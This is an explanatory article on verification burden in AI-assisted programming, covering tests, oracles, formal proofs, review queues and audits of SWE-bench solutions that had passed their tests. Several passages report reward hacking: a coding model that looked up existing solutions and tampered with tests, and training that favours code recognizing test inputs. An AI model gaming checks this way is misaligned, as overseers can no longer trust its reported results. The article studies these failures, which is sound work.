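# Verification burden in AI-assisted software engineering

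## What checking software involves and why it is called the easy case

Verification burden is the time, expertise and delay it takes to establish that a change to a computer program is correct and fit to keep. Programmers have always had some of this burden, because they make mistakes and read one another's work to find them. It has become a subject of research since 2022, when tools built on large language models (AI systems that learn to produce text, including code, from very large collections of it) came into wide use and began to write code faster than people can read it. It also interests researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, many of whom treat software as the field where people can check an AI system's work most easily.

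### One change, from request to upkeep

Suppose an online shop wants to accept returns up to 30 days after purchase. Someone records the request as an issue, an entry in a shared list of tasks where developers discuss what the program should do. The shop keeps all its code, called the codebase, in a repository, which stores a history of every change. A developer takes the issue and opens a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect anyone else's. She records each related set of edits as a commit, a labelled change that anyone on the team can reverse. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes this as the typical routine on GitHub, a widely used site for storing code and working on it together.

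The developer also writes tests, which are small programs that run the new code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. One test might check that the shop accepts a purchase ten days old, and another that it refuses one forty days old. A set of tests is called a test suite, and the source of the expected answers is called the test oracle. Here the oracle is the developer's own reading of the request, but elsewhere it may be a written specification or an older program that already gives the right answers. Rerunning the suite after every edit takes almost no effort. But if her code wrongly refuses a purchase exactly 30 days old, neither of these two tests will reveal the error. A wrong solution that passes all its tests is called a false pass.

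When the code seems ready, a developer opens a pull request, a proposal to add her changes to the shared code (Meta calls it a diff). According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the pull request's page contains a discussion, the list of commits, the results of automated checks and a comparison of the old and new files. Another developer then does a code review, reading the change to find faults, judge its design and learn what it does. He may ask for alterations or approve the change without comment, which leaves no record of how closely he read it. A human review with at least one written comment is called a substantive review. Finally, a maintainer, who is responsible for what goes into the project, merges the pull request into the shared codebase, and the change reaches customers with the next release.

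Most of the code's life comes after that. Engineers at Google define software engineering as "programming integrated over time", and say the eventual need for change is one thing that distinguishes it from just writing programs. Suppose the shop later extends the limit to 60 days in one country. If the first developer typed the number 30 into four different files, her successor has to find all four. The first developer's code passed every test but has poor maintainability, which is how easily later developers can understand and change it. The code may also have a latent defect, a fault that passes the checks before merging and shows up later. For example, a customer in New Zealand might buy something when it is still the previous day on the shop's computers, and lose a day of the return period. The team can revert the change by merging another one that undoes it, but somebody still has to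 find the customers whom the shop wrongly turned away.

### Three generations of AI tools

Demirer and colleagues sort the AI tools now used in this routine by how much they do before a person reviews their output. Autocomplete came first. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, suggests the next lines of code as the developer types, and she accepts or rejects each suggestion immediately.

From early 2025, several products offered agents that work beside the developer. The developer describes a task in ordinary language, then watches and approves proposed changes as the agent navigates the codebase, edits several files, runs the tests and revises its work. Agents that work alone followed soon after. On 19 May 2025, GitHub introduced one that can be assigned an issue like a human colleague. It starts a cloud machine, finds the relevant code, changes it, runs tests and places its commits in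 a draft pull request. The developer is notified only after that, when there is something to review. The two kinds of agent differ in the size of the task and how closely anyone supervises it, but the line between them is blurry in practice because products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work either way.

With each generation of AI coding tools, developers have checked the work later and had more to check at once. A developer who uses autocomplete reads a few lines at a time, with the problem fresh in her mind. A developer who gives an agent a whole issue first sees the result as a finished pull request, perhaps with tests that the same agent wrote. If the agent took "up to 30 days" to mean fewer than 30, its tests may well repeat the mistake and therefore pass.

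### The argument from verifiable tasks

AI companies train their systems partly on human approval. People rate or compare outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The method depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises concerns about a plan to hand alignment research itself over to AI agents. It argues that much of this research consists of tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so approval does not indicate correctness. Training on that approval also selects for work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

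One reply is to rely on approval only where people can verify the result, and to look for other methods elsewhere. Software is the standard example of work that people can verify. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, from "fuzzy" ones, and give writing code for an experiment as an example of a crisp task. They add that work that looks crisp often contains many small judgement calls.

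There is a strong case that software is easy to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku takes much longer to fill in than to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Wei adds that people can increase this asymmetry by doing some of the work in advance. Checking a stranger's code by reading it is tedious, but once somebody has prepared test cases with ample coverage, anyone can quickly check any number of solutions. Leetcode, a site of programming exercises, works this way.

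From this he derives what he calls verifier's law: the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability down into five properties:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- solutions can be ranked from better to worse, instead of merely passing or failing.

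Code with a good test suite has most of these. Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), says an AI system can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts and be rewarded for the good ones. Developers of AI models act on the same reasoning. The technical report for *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a recent model, says coding is particularly well suited to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) because automated tests can evaluate candidate solutions and give feedback at scale.

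Tests also help after training, when the system is at work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), an essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, explains that an agent can write its own test suite and then keep improving the program against it, so a bad early decision seldom ruins the result. Greenblatt set AI systems to work on two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of labour. With an hour or two of guidance at the start and some nudging along the way, they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work.

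Software errors are also usually recoverable. The team can undo a bad commit, and most faults in a shop's return policy do no lasting harm. Bowkis and colleagues note that in most fields repeated trials eventually reveal undetected errors, but that alignment research lacks this safeguard because one mistaken verdict could put a dangerous system into use. If people struggle with verification even in ordinary software, which has this safeguard, then the policy of trusting approval wherever results are verifiable applies to fewer cases than it appears to.

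Wei's own examples suggest some limits. He lists certain data-processing programs among the tasks where understanding someone else's code and confirming that it works take as long as writing it. The layperson who tries out the photo site can see that pictures load, but not whether it stores passwords safely or what it will cost to change next year.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, rejects the general rule that checking is easier than doing. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he traces most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, to this point. He expects that if he picked a random item in his house, such as a keyboard, refrigerator or water bottle, and researched it in depth, he would usually find flaws that he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers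 have little reason to fix such flaws because buyers do not know to look for them. He argues that delegation in general goes wrong for the same reason. People who hand over work do not know which properties to check, so the work they get back is poor in those respects.

A comment below the essay applies this to software. Someone building an app pays a contractor for part of it, receives a large block of C code, and needs to know whether it does what they want and is free of security holes. Formal verification tools are meant to settle both questions by proving mathematically that a program meets a precise statement of its purpose. The commenter argues that, in practice, writing that statement takes at least as much work as writing the code, and that the buyer often doesn't understand what they want well enough to write it. Another participant suggests that checking can be harder than writing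 because an author can stick to techniques she understands, while a checker has to deal with whatever someone else chose to do. In an extreme case from computer science, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

On one reading, this weakens the case for software less than it might seem. Several commenters object that a fair comparison is between checking a thing and making that same thing. A shopper may miss many flaws in a refrigerator and still do far better by choosing one than by building one, and a reviewer who finds a piece of code too hard to follow can send it back for simplification. That leaves wrong code that a reviewer confidently approves, which one commenter guesses is rare with a good reviewer. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher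 at OpenAI, expected that people would find it very difficult to evaluate a whole codebase written by a model, because of subtle bugs. But confirming a bug is much easier than finding it, so a second model that points out suspected bugs would make the job easier.

These replies shift the dispute from principle to how often checking is hard and how much effort it takes, and Wentworth's household goods are weak evidence on those questions. Stronger support for his side has come from people who train coding agents. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba argues that the old asymmetry has reversed for such agents, because producing an elaborate candidate solution has become easy and verifying it reliably is now the harder problem. The team reasons that every automatic check is a stand-in for what somebody wanted, and people often cannot say in full what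 they want until a counterexample shows them what they left out. Tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what people want, while expert review covers more but does not scale.

On three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming tasks from GitHub, the team's model at first "resolved" 28.57% of tasks through exploits such as looking up the existing solution or tampering with the tests. After the team filtered out badly specified tasks and began monitoring the agent's behaviour, that share fell to 0.56%, and legitimate solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. So the team could repair checking by test in this case, but doing so required a second layer of checks on the first.

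### Three questions about a change

People disagree partly because "verify" covers several jobs. Alperen Keles, whose writing on the subject Wei recommends, separates facts a machine can check from the wider human judgement of whether a program is right. Keles also doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system. There are three things to find out about the shop's new return policy, and "cheap" and "timely" mean something different for each.

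**Does the code do what was asked on the cases tried?** The shop's two tests, at ten and forty days, check this. Each run takes a little computer time and no expert attention, although somebody must first check that the expected results are right. The results arrive within seconds or minutes, while the developer or the agent is still working and can fix what failed. Wei's argument is strongest for this question.

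A reviewer also has to check that the software works as intended in all the cases that matter, including purchases on the thirtieth day, customers in distant time zones, people who click the refund button twice and people who try to cheat. Tests can't cover every case, so the reviewer must rely partly on reading the code and reasoning about it. Checking would count as low-effort if the reviewer could reach well-founded confidence in much less time than she would need to write the code herself, without calling in a specialist. To be timely, it has to happen before a customer or an attacker runs into the fault, and without leaving finished work in a queue for days because reviewers' hours are limited.

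**Is it worth keeping?** A correct change may still duplicate code that the organization already has, or add an unused feature that developers must work around. A maintainer can judge this with little effort if one careful reading shows how much upkeep the change will need. The judgement needs to come before other code depends on the change, because removal gets harder after that. However, the decisive evidence tends to come months later, when a different developer tries to alter the code. Passing tests offers little reassurance that a change is worth keeping. Redwood Research's two large projects yielded months' worth of useful work, but Greenblatt still rated the quality of the code as low. He considers judgement about such matters a major bottleneck even on very well-specified tasks, and thinks it is improving substantially more slowly than agents' general ability.

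A reviewer who approves a pull request gives one answer to all three questions. The record looks the same whether she studied the code for an hour or glanced at passing tests, and an AI system that learns from such approvals receives the same reward either way.

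## What theory says about tests, proofs and review queues

### Tests try only some of the inputs

To count the days in a return period, the online shop's program has to know whether February has 29 days. Suppose a developer, or a coding agent, writes this function in the language Python:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The percent sign gives the remainder after division, so the function returns "true" for every year that is a multiple of four. Its author tests it on 2023, 2024 and 2025, then adds 2000 because century years have a special rule. The function gives the right answer for all four years, but it is wrong for 1900 and 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is a multiple of 400. The test on 2000 doesn't reveal the error because 2000 is a multiple of 400, so it is a leap year under both the short rule and the full one.

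The function fails on three years in every 400, so someone who tested years at random would need about 400 of them for a 95% chance of finding a failure.

Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) argues that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. His example was a circuit in a machine at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2^54 possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right.

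Dijkstra's maxim is slightly too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the maxim, points out that if a function has a small, finite set of inputs, someone can try them all. For the leap-year function, the calendar rule and the remainder on division by four both repeat every 400 years, so testing 400 consecutive years shows whether the function is correct for every year. But the tester has to read the code to know this, because someone who could only run the function could not rule out that it treats the year 3017 differently. Dijkstra's remedy was to stop treating programs as black boxes and to build them so that their structure helps a reader show that they are correct.

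He also explained why this is more urgent for large programs. If a program has N parts, each correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability about p^N. A program with 1,000 parts, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct. The formula assumes that faults occur independently and that the program is correct only if every part is.

### Somebody has to supply the right answers

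A test on the year 1900 would expose the fault only if its author knew that 1900 was not a leap year. An author who believes that every fourth year is a leap year will expect "true" for 1900, and the test will pass the faulty function and fail a correct one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys research on this problem of telling whether a program has behaved correctly.

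The best oracle is a formal specification that a tool can compare with the output. Without one, testers can sometimes get the expected answers from another source, such as an earlier version of the program, although that version may have the same fault and can't help with new features. They can also look for behaviour that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash, but the leap-year function never crashes. A third option is to check a known relation between several outputs, which Barr and colleagues discuss as metamorphic testing. For example, any 400 consecutive years contain 97 leap years. The faulty function gives 100, so a tester can discover the mistake without ever having thought about 1900.

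When none of these is adequate, the last resort is a person who knows what the software should do. Barr and colleagues report that this is usual in industry, where practitioners seldom write specifications, let alone formal ones. Researchers have worked for decades on generating test inputs automatically, but that work does not establish what the program should do with those inputs.

An AI coding tool can write both the inputs and the expected outputs for a test. But if it misread the problem when writing the code, the expected outputs probably contain the same mistake, so someone still has to check them. Checking them can take as much knowledge of the problem as writing the program.

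### No general procedure can decide what programs do

No tool can determine, for every program, whether it is correct. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

If a tool could tell whether any given program computes leap years correctly, it could also tell whether any given program stops, which no general procedure can do. For any program A, one can write a new program that runs A to the end and then returns the right leap-year answer. The new program is correct exactly when A eventually stops, so checking it with the tool would reveal whether A stops.

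The theorem concerns all programs at once, on an idealized computer with unlimited memory. People can still settle particular cases, and a reader who knows the calendar can settle the leap-year function in a minute. The theorem also allows tools that err in only one direction, such as one that flags every faulty program along with some correct ones, and checkers that accept only programs that come with a proof of correctness.

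### How much a passing result is worth

Most software has tests but no proof, so it matters how much passing the tests should raise confidence in the code. That depends on the tests and on how often the author writes correct code.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 attempts at a programming task, and 600 are correct. If the tests pass every correct attempt and 10% of the wrong ones, 640 attempts pass, and a passing attempt is 94% likely to be correct. On a harder task, where only 50 of the 1,000 attempts are correct, the same tests pass those 50 and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so a passing attempt is only 34% likely to be correct.

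If p is the share of attempts that are correct, and f is the share of wrong attempts that pass, then the chance that a passing solution is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The numerator counts the correct attempts and the denominator counts everything that passes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives a more general version that allows for tests that reject some correct work. Such tests lower the ratio further.

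The formula explains why the same test suite can be adequate for an experienced developer's code and inadequate for code from a system working beyond its abilities. A reviewer sees the same passing tests in both cases. To interpret that result, she needs some idea of p, which is hard to estimate for a new kind of task, and of f, which is hard to estimate without better tests than she has.

A second check can help a lot if it makes different mistakes. If it also passes 10% of wrong attempts, independently of the first, only 1% get through both. On the hard task, this raises the chance that a passing solution is correct from 34% to 84%. Independence is a strong assumption, though. In the mathematics benchmark data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight AI judges. A review adds less than this calculation suggests if the reviewer interprets the request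 the same way as the author of the tests.

### Retries and training against the tests

An agent whose code fails can easily try again. If each attempt is independent and the agent submits one that passes, retries do not change the odds that a submitted solution is correct. They do make the agent more likely to submit something, so wrong submissions increase along with right ones.

If the agent gets one attempt at each of 100 tasks as hard as the one above, where p is 5% and f is 10%, it submits about 5 correct solutions and 10 wrong ones, and reports failure on the other 85. With up to ten attempts per task, it submits about 27 correct solutions and 52 wrong ones. With no limit, it eventually submits a solution for every task, and about 66 of the 100 are wrong.

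Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks, and on such a mix, a passing solution does become less likely to be correct as the agent makes more attempts. Suppose half the tasks have a p of 60% and half have a p of 5%. After one attempt at each, 83% of the passing solutions are correct. With unlimited attempts, this falls to 64%, because the agent passes the easy tasks early and the later passes come mostly from the hard ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this pattern on a benchmark of short programming problems. The wrong solutions that passed often had mundane bugs. One was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests did not catch this because they contained only whole numbers.

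Whether another attempt is worthwhile then depends on how much harm a wrong solution does. If a false pass does c times as much harm as a correct solution does good, an attempt is worthwhile on average only when p is larger than c(1 − p)f. With c at 4 and f at 10%, the easy task meets this condition (0.60 against 0.16) and the hard one fails it (0.05 against 0.38), even if computing time is free. With c at 4, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared.

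So far we have treated f as fixed, but training can change it. Reinforcement learning makes whatever passed more common. In the easy task, 600 of 1,000 attempts are correct, 40 are wrong but pass, and 360 fail. If training halves the failures and increases both kinds of passing attempt in proportion, p rises from 60% to 77% and f from 10% to 22%. The chance that a passing solution is correct stays at 94%, because the rise in p offsets the rise in f.

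The model may find a way to pass that is more reliable than an honest attempt. On the hard task, an honest attempt passes 14.5% of the time, while code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers passes every time. A reward for passing favours the second strategy, and as the model uses it more often, f rises without a matching rise in p. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on imperfect checks may learn to exploit them, and the Qwen Team's model looked up solutions and tampered with tests.

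Even without deliberate exploits, f depends on the model as well as the test suite. Iyengar found that more capable models had a higher f on the same tests, plausibly because their wrong answers are closer to being right. Their passing solutions can still be more trustworthy, since p is higher too. But a team that measured f for one model would have to measure it again after switching to a newer one.

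### Proofs that a machine can check

Everything above follows from f being greater than zero. If f is zero, meaning the check never passes wrong work, the formula gives 100% however rarely the author succeeds, and an agent can retry any number of times without letting an error through.

In machine-checked proof, someone writes a specification, which states precisely in a formal language what a program must do. A person or an AI system then writes a proof that the program meets the specification for every input. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Because there are so many steps, a computer checks them, usually with a small program called a kernel.

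Because the kernel checks the proof, nobody needs to read it or trust its author. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) makes the optimistic case for software. A senior engineer who audits 5,000 lines of an agent's code for subtle faults works slowly and misses things. If the agent also supplies a proof, the kernel can check that the code meets a formal specification of perhaps 25 lines, and the engineer can concentrate on reviewing the specification.

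On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI system. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that it came without a paper. It consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

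The communities applied four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out eight days earlier on his blog, Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

- The formal statement has to say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
- The code has to compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did, and they obtained identical copies of the underlying proof.
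- The code has to prove that statement and not a similar-looking one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a fresh file that contained only Mathlib's version.
- The proof has to be valid even if Lean itself has a fault. Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The computing was modest for such a result. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) that compiling the code took about 100 gigabytes of memory, and that one independent checker verified the exported proof in under 28 minutes and another in 3 minutes 15 seconds. None of the four checks required anyone to read the 17 million lines.

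### The specification problem

The certification went quickly partly because specialists had already done the hardest human task. They had agreed on the meaning of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone proved it, and they had checked the few lines of Lean that express it.

This is not always so, even in mathematics. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one causes more trouble, because Lean will accept a proof of it. OpenAI released 290 papers with accompanying Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code passed Lean's checks could easily have assumed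 so.

Statements can also be long when you include the definitions behind them. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very large theorem in algebra, depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

Ordinary software usually lacks a short specification that everyone accepts. The leap-year rule has one, but "accept returns up to 30 days after purchase" is still too vague. A formal version would have to state whose clock counts, when the period starts for an order that arrives in two parcels, and what happens if the payment company does not respond. By then it might be as long as the program, and people would have to read it just as carefully. Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, which has stayed the same since 1859, the shop's policy may also change.

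Omissions from a specification are hard to notice. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in ascending order but doesn't require it to contain the original items. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will accept the proof. A proof also covers only the properties that somebody wrote down, which rarely include whether the code will be easy to change or whether the business needed the feature.

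Formal proof suits some software. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Its engineers model the system in Lean, prove security properties of the model, then run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results. Access rules are a good candidate because a few properties matter a great deal and seldom change. The proofs apply only to the model, though, so AWS still relies on testing to check that the production code matches it.

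### How much faster writing helps

Where tests and proofs leave the question open, a person has to read the change, and the limit becomes the number of hours that people have. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used to work out how much extra processors speed up a calculation, describes the effect of speeding up only part of a job. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people who work with AI agents. If a share w of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

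1 / ((1 − w) + w/k)

times faster.

Suppose a feature takes 100 hours, with 40 for writing code, 20 for checking it, and 40 for everything else, such as agreeing on what to build and releasing it. An AI tool that makes writing five times faster cuts the writing to 8 hours and the total to 68, so the team is 1.47 times as fast. Even if writing took no time, the team would be only 1.67 times as fast.

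The code may also become harder to check, because there is more of it or because no person on the team wrote it. If checking grows by half, from 20 hours to 30, the total is 78 hours and the gain drops to 1.28 times. Checking would have to grow to 52 hours, 2.6 times its original length, to cancel the benefit of faster writing.

These shares are illustrative, and real ones vary. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that writing and testing code together make up roughly 25% to 35% of software development. On that estimate, making both instantaneous would make development as a whole 1.33 to 1.54 times as fast.

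The calculation assumes that the stages follow one another, the amount of work is fixed, and AI does nothing to shorten the other 40 hours. An agent that also helped with debugging or documentation would save more time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* also raises a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which is that people with faster tools tend to take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. A team that does this will produce more changes, each of which needs review.

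### How review queues grow

Queueing theory shows how delays grow when changes arrive faster but review capacity stays the same. In the simplest standard model, if a team can review an average of 10 changes a day, the average time from submission to the end of review is 1/(10 − a) days, where a is the average number of changes that arrive each day.

| Changes arriving per day | Average number waiting or under review | Average time to get through |
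|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.3 | a third of a day |
| 9 | 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 19 | 2 days |

The review itself takes a tenth of a day in each row, and the rest is waiting. A 36% increase in load, from 7 changes a day to 9.5, makes each change take six times as long to get through review because changes arrive irregularly. After a busy morning, a team with plenty of spare capacity catches up by the afternoon, but a team that is nearly always occupied is still behind when the next busy morning comes.

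If a team can review 10 changes a day, the queue never reaches a stable length once 10 or more arrive each day. If AI tools doubled arrivals from 7 a day to 14, the backlog would grow by 4 a day. Harder reviews can also overload the queue. If each review takes 50% longer, capacity falls from 10 a day to 6.7, and the team can no longer keep up with 7 changes a day, even though nobody is writing more code.

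The model assumes that changes arrive at random around a steady average, that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and that the team works like a single reviewer taking one change at a time. It gives long-run averages, so it is little help in predicting any particular week. Its least realistic assumption is that people do not react to the queue. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes work piling up in this way when review capacity stays fixed, but developers who see a long queue may hold back or combine changes, and managers may assign more reviewers.

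Reviewers may also read faster. That shortens the queue immediately, but by the false-pass formula it also raises the share of approved changes that are wrong. If 60% of submitted changes are correct, and hurried reviewers approve 20% of the wrong ones instead of 10%, that share rises from about 6% to 12%. The team would see the quicker reviews in its records immediately, but would find the extra faults later, if at all.

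## Audits of AI-written code that had passed its tests

Passing tests is weaker evidence that code is correct when many wrong solutions also pass, and most projects have no way to count those solutions. Researchers can count them using coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with tests for grading the answers. Because many AI systems attempt the same tasks, researchers can collect hundreds or thousands of passing solutions and check, by hand or with better tests, how many are wrong.

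### How SWE-bench Verified grades a solution

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, is the best-known benchmark that uses real software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. Each task is based on a GitHub issue that a developer fixed with a pull request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and produces a patch, which is a set of edits. It doesn't see the tests or the developer's fix, which researchers call the gold patch.

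A grading program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other group already passes on the old code, so a failure there means the patch has broken something else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

One of the tasks concerns seaborn, a charting library whose function for fitting a curve to data points could not handle missing values. The developer who fixed it added a test with missing values in both x and y. Any patch that passes this test and the other tests counts as a solution without anyone reading it.

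In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench, and AI companies came to report their scores on it whenever they launched a new model. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organization Epoch AI's page on how it runs the benchmark, 93 software developers helped screen the tasks. Three people checked each task for a clear description and suitable tests. Such screening is better at finding unfair tests than missing ones, because finding a missing test requires imagining mistakes that nobody has made yet.

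### What closer checks found

An early audit examined much shorter programs. HumanEval is a set of 164 tasks in which an AI system completes a single Python function from a short description, with fewer than ten tests per task on average. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that raised the average to 764. It had ChatGPT read a correct solution to each task and propose about 30 demanding inputs, then made small random changes to these to produce up to 1,000 more. A function failed if its output differed from the correct solution's on any input. About 14% of the GPT-4 solutions that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

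In one task, ChatGPT had to write a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common, in ascending order. Its function sorted the numbers correctly but then converted the result to a set, a Python structure that does not preserve order. The function passed the original tests because their results happened to come out in the right order, but it fails when the list 6, 8, 1 is compared with itself.

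EvalPlus also found 18 defects in HumanEval's own reference solutions, which serve as the test oracle. One solution, a date checker, rejected 31 December 1999. A selection of about 16 tests per task caught nearly as many wrong solutions as the full set of hundreds. The researchers could make that selection only because they already had a large collection of wrong solutions and could see which tests caught them.

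Real projects are harder to audit because a patch may affect code in several files. For *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), three of the researchers independently read 251 passing patches from one AI agent and compared them with the gold patches. They judged that 31% had passed only because the tests were weak: 32 patches were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and 9 changed different files or functions from the gold patch. In another 33%, the issue or the comments below it already contained the solution.

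Aleithan and colleagues' example of an incorrect patch suggests that some of their verdicts are too harsh. The task was to add a way to go through one of the ordered collections in Django, a web framework, in reverse. The gold patch reversed the dictionary that holds the items, while the agent's patch reversed only the dictionary's keys, and Aleithan and colleagues concluded that the two gave different results. But reversing a dictionary in Python means going through its keys in reverse order, so on this description the two patches do the same thing. The three readers may have mistaken an unfamiliar solution for a wrong one.

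Later audits ran the code. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks, looked for patches that behaved differently from the gold patch, and checked the differences by hand. The seaborn task was among those whose tests they found inadequate. A patch from an IBM agent deleted missing values from the x and y columns separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed a new one in which only the x column had missing values.

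They also found faults in the grading program, which reads each test's name and result from a text log. It misread many entries longer than one line, and in one Django task it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Fixing these faults changed the records for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and exposed 79 wrong patches that had counted as passes. The fixes and new tests together exposed 169 such patches.

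Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three agents in three steps. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so they first ran all the projects' other existing tests as well, and 7.8% of the patches failed.

Next, their tool PatchDiff used a language model to write tests that would give different results for a patch and the gold patch. It succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. A difference is not always an error, so they judged a sample of 77 of these patches by hand. They found that 22 were certainly wrong and 4 were correct. They could not decide on the other 51 because the issue did not specify which behaviour its author wanted. Counting only the certain cases, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

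One wrong patch was for SymPy, an algebra library. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy rejected ordinary points with a false error that their coordinates were imaginary. The gold patch corrected the check for imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates.

In *SWE-ABS*, the most aggressive audit so far, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that the tests are weak because developers wrote them to confirm one particular fix and did not need to tell good patches from bad ones in general. Their system finds the lines of code that a fix affects and writes tests that run them. It then has a language model write subtly faulty versions of the gold patch that pass the existing tests, and adds tests that catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041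 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents.

In one Django task, the code had to give another program a database password through a setting that accepts only text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, even though they fail when a user has entered the password as a number.

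| Audit | Benchmark | Passing solutions judged wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | HumanEval | 14% (GPT-4) | GPT-4 fell from 88.4% to 76.2% |
| Aleithan and colleagues | SWE-bench | 31% | One agent fell from 12.5% to 4.0%, mostly for reasons other than weak tests |
| Yu and colleagues, *UTBoost* | SWE-bench Verified | 3% (top agent) | Top agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% |
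| Wang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | about 11% | Three agents fell by about 6 points on average |
| Yu and colleagues, *SWE-ABS* | SWE-bench Verified | 20% | Top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% |

The results for SWE-bench Verified range from 3% to 20%, largely because some audits were much more thorough than others, though the agents also differed. The 3% figure is surely too low, since *UTBoost* found weak tests in only 26 of the 500 tasks, while *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for half of them.

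The high figure may be somewhat too high. *SWE-ABS* relies on language models to decide which behaviour counts as wrong, and Wang and colleagues could not settle two thirds of their cases even by hand. In a small check of such verdicts, reported in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), two people who did not know the models' verdicts reviewed 15 patches that language models had identified as false passes. One judged 10 of them incorrect, and the other judged 12 incorrect.

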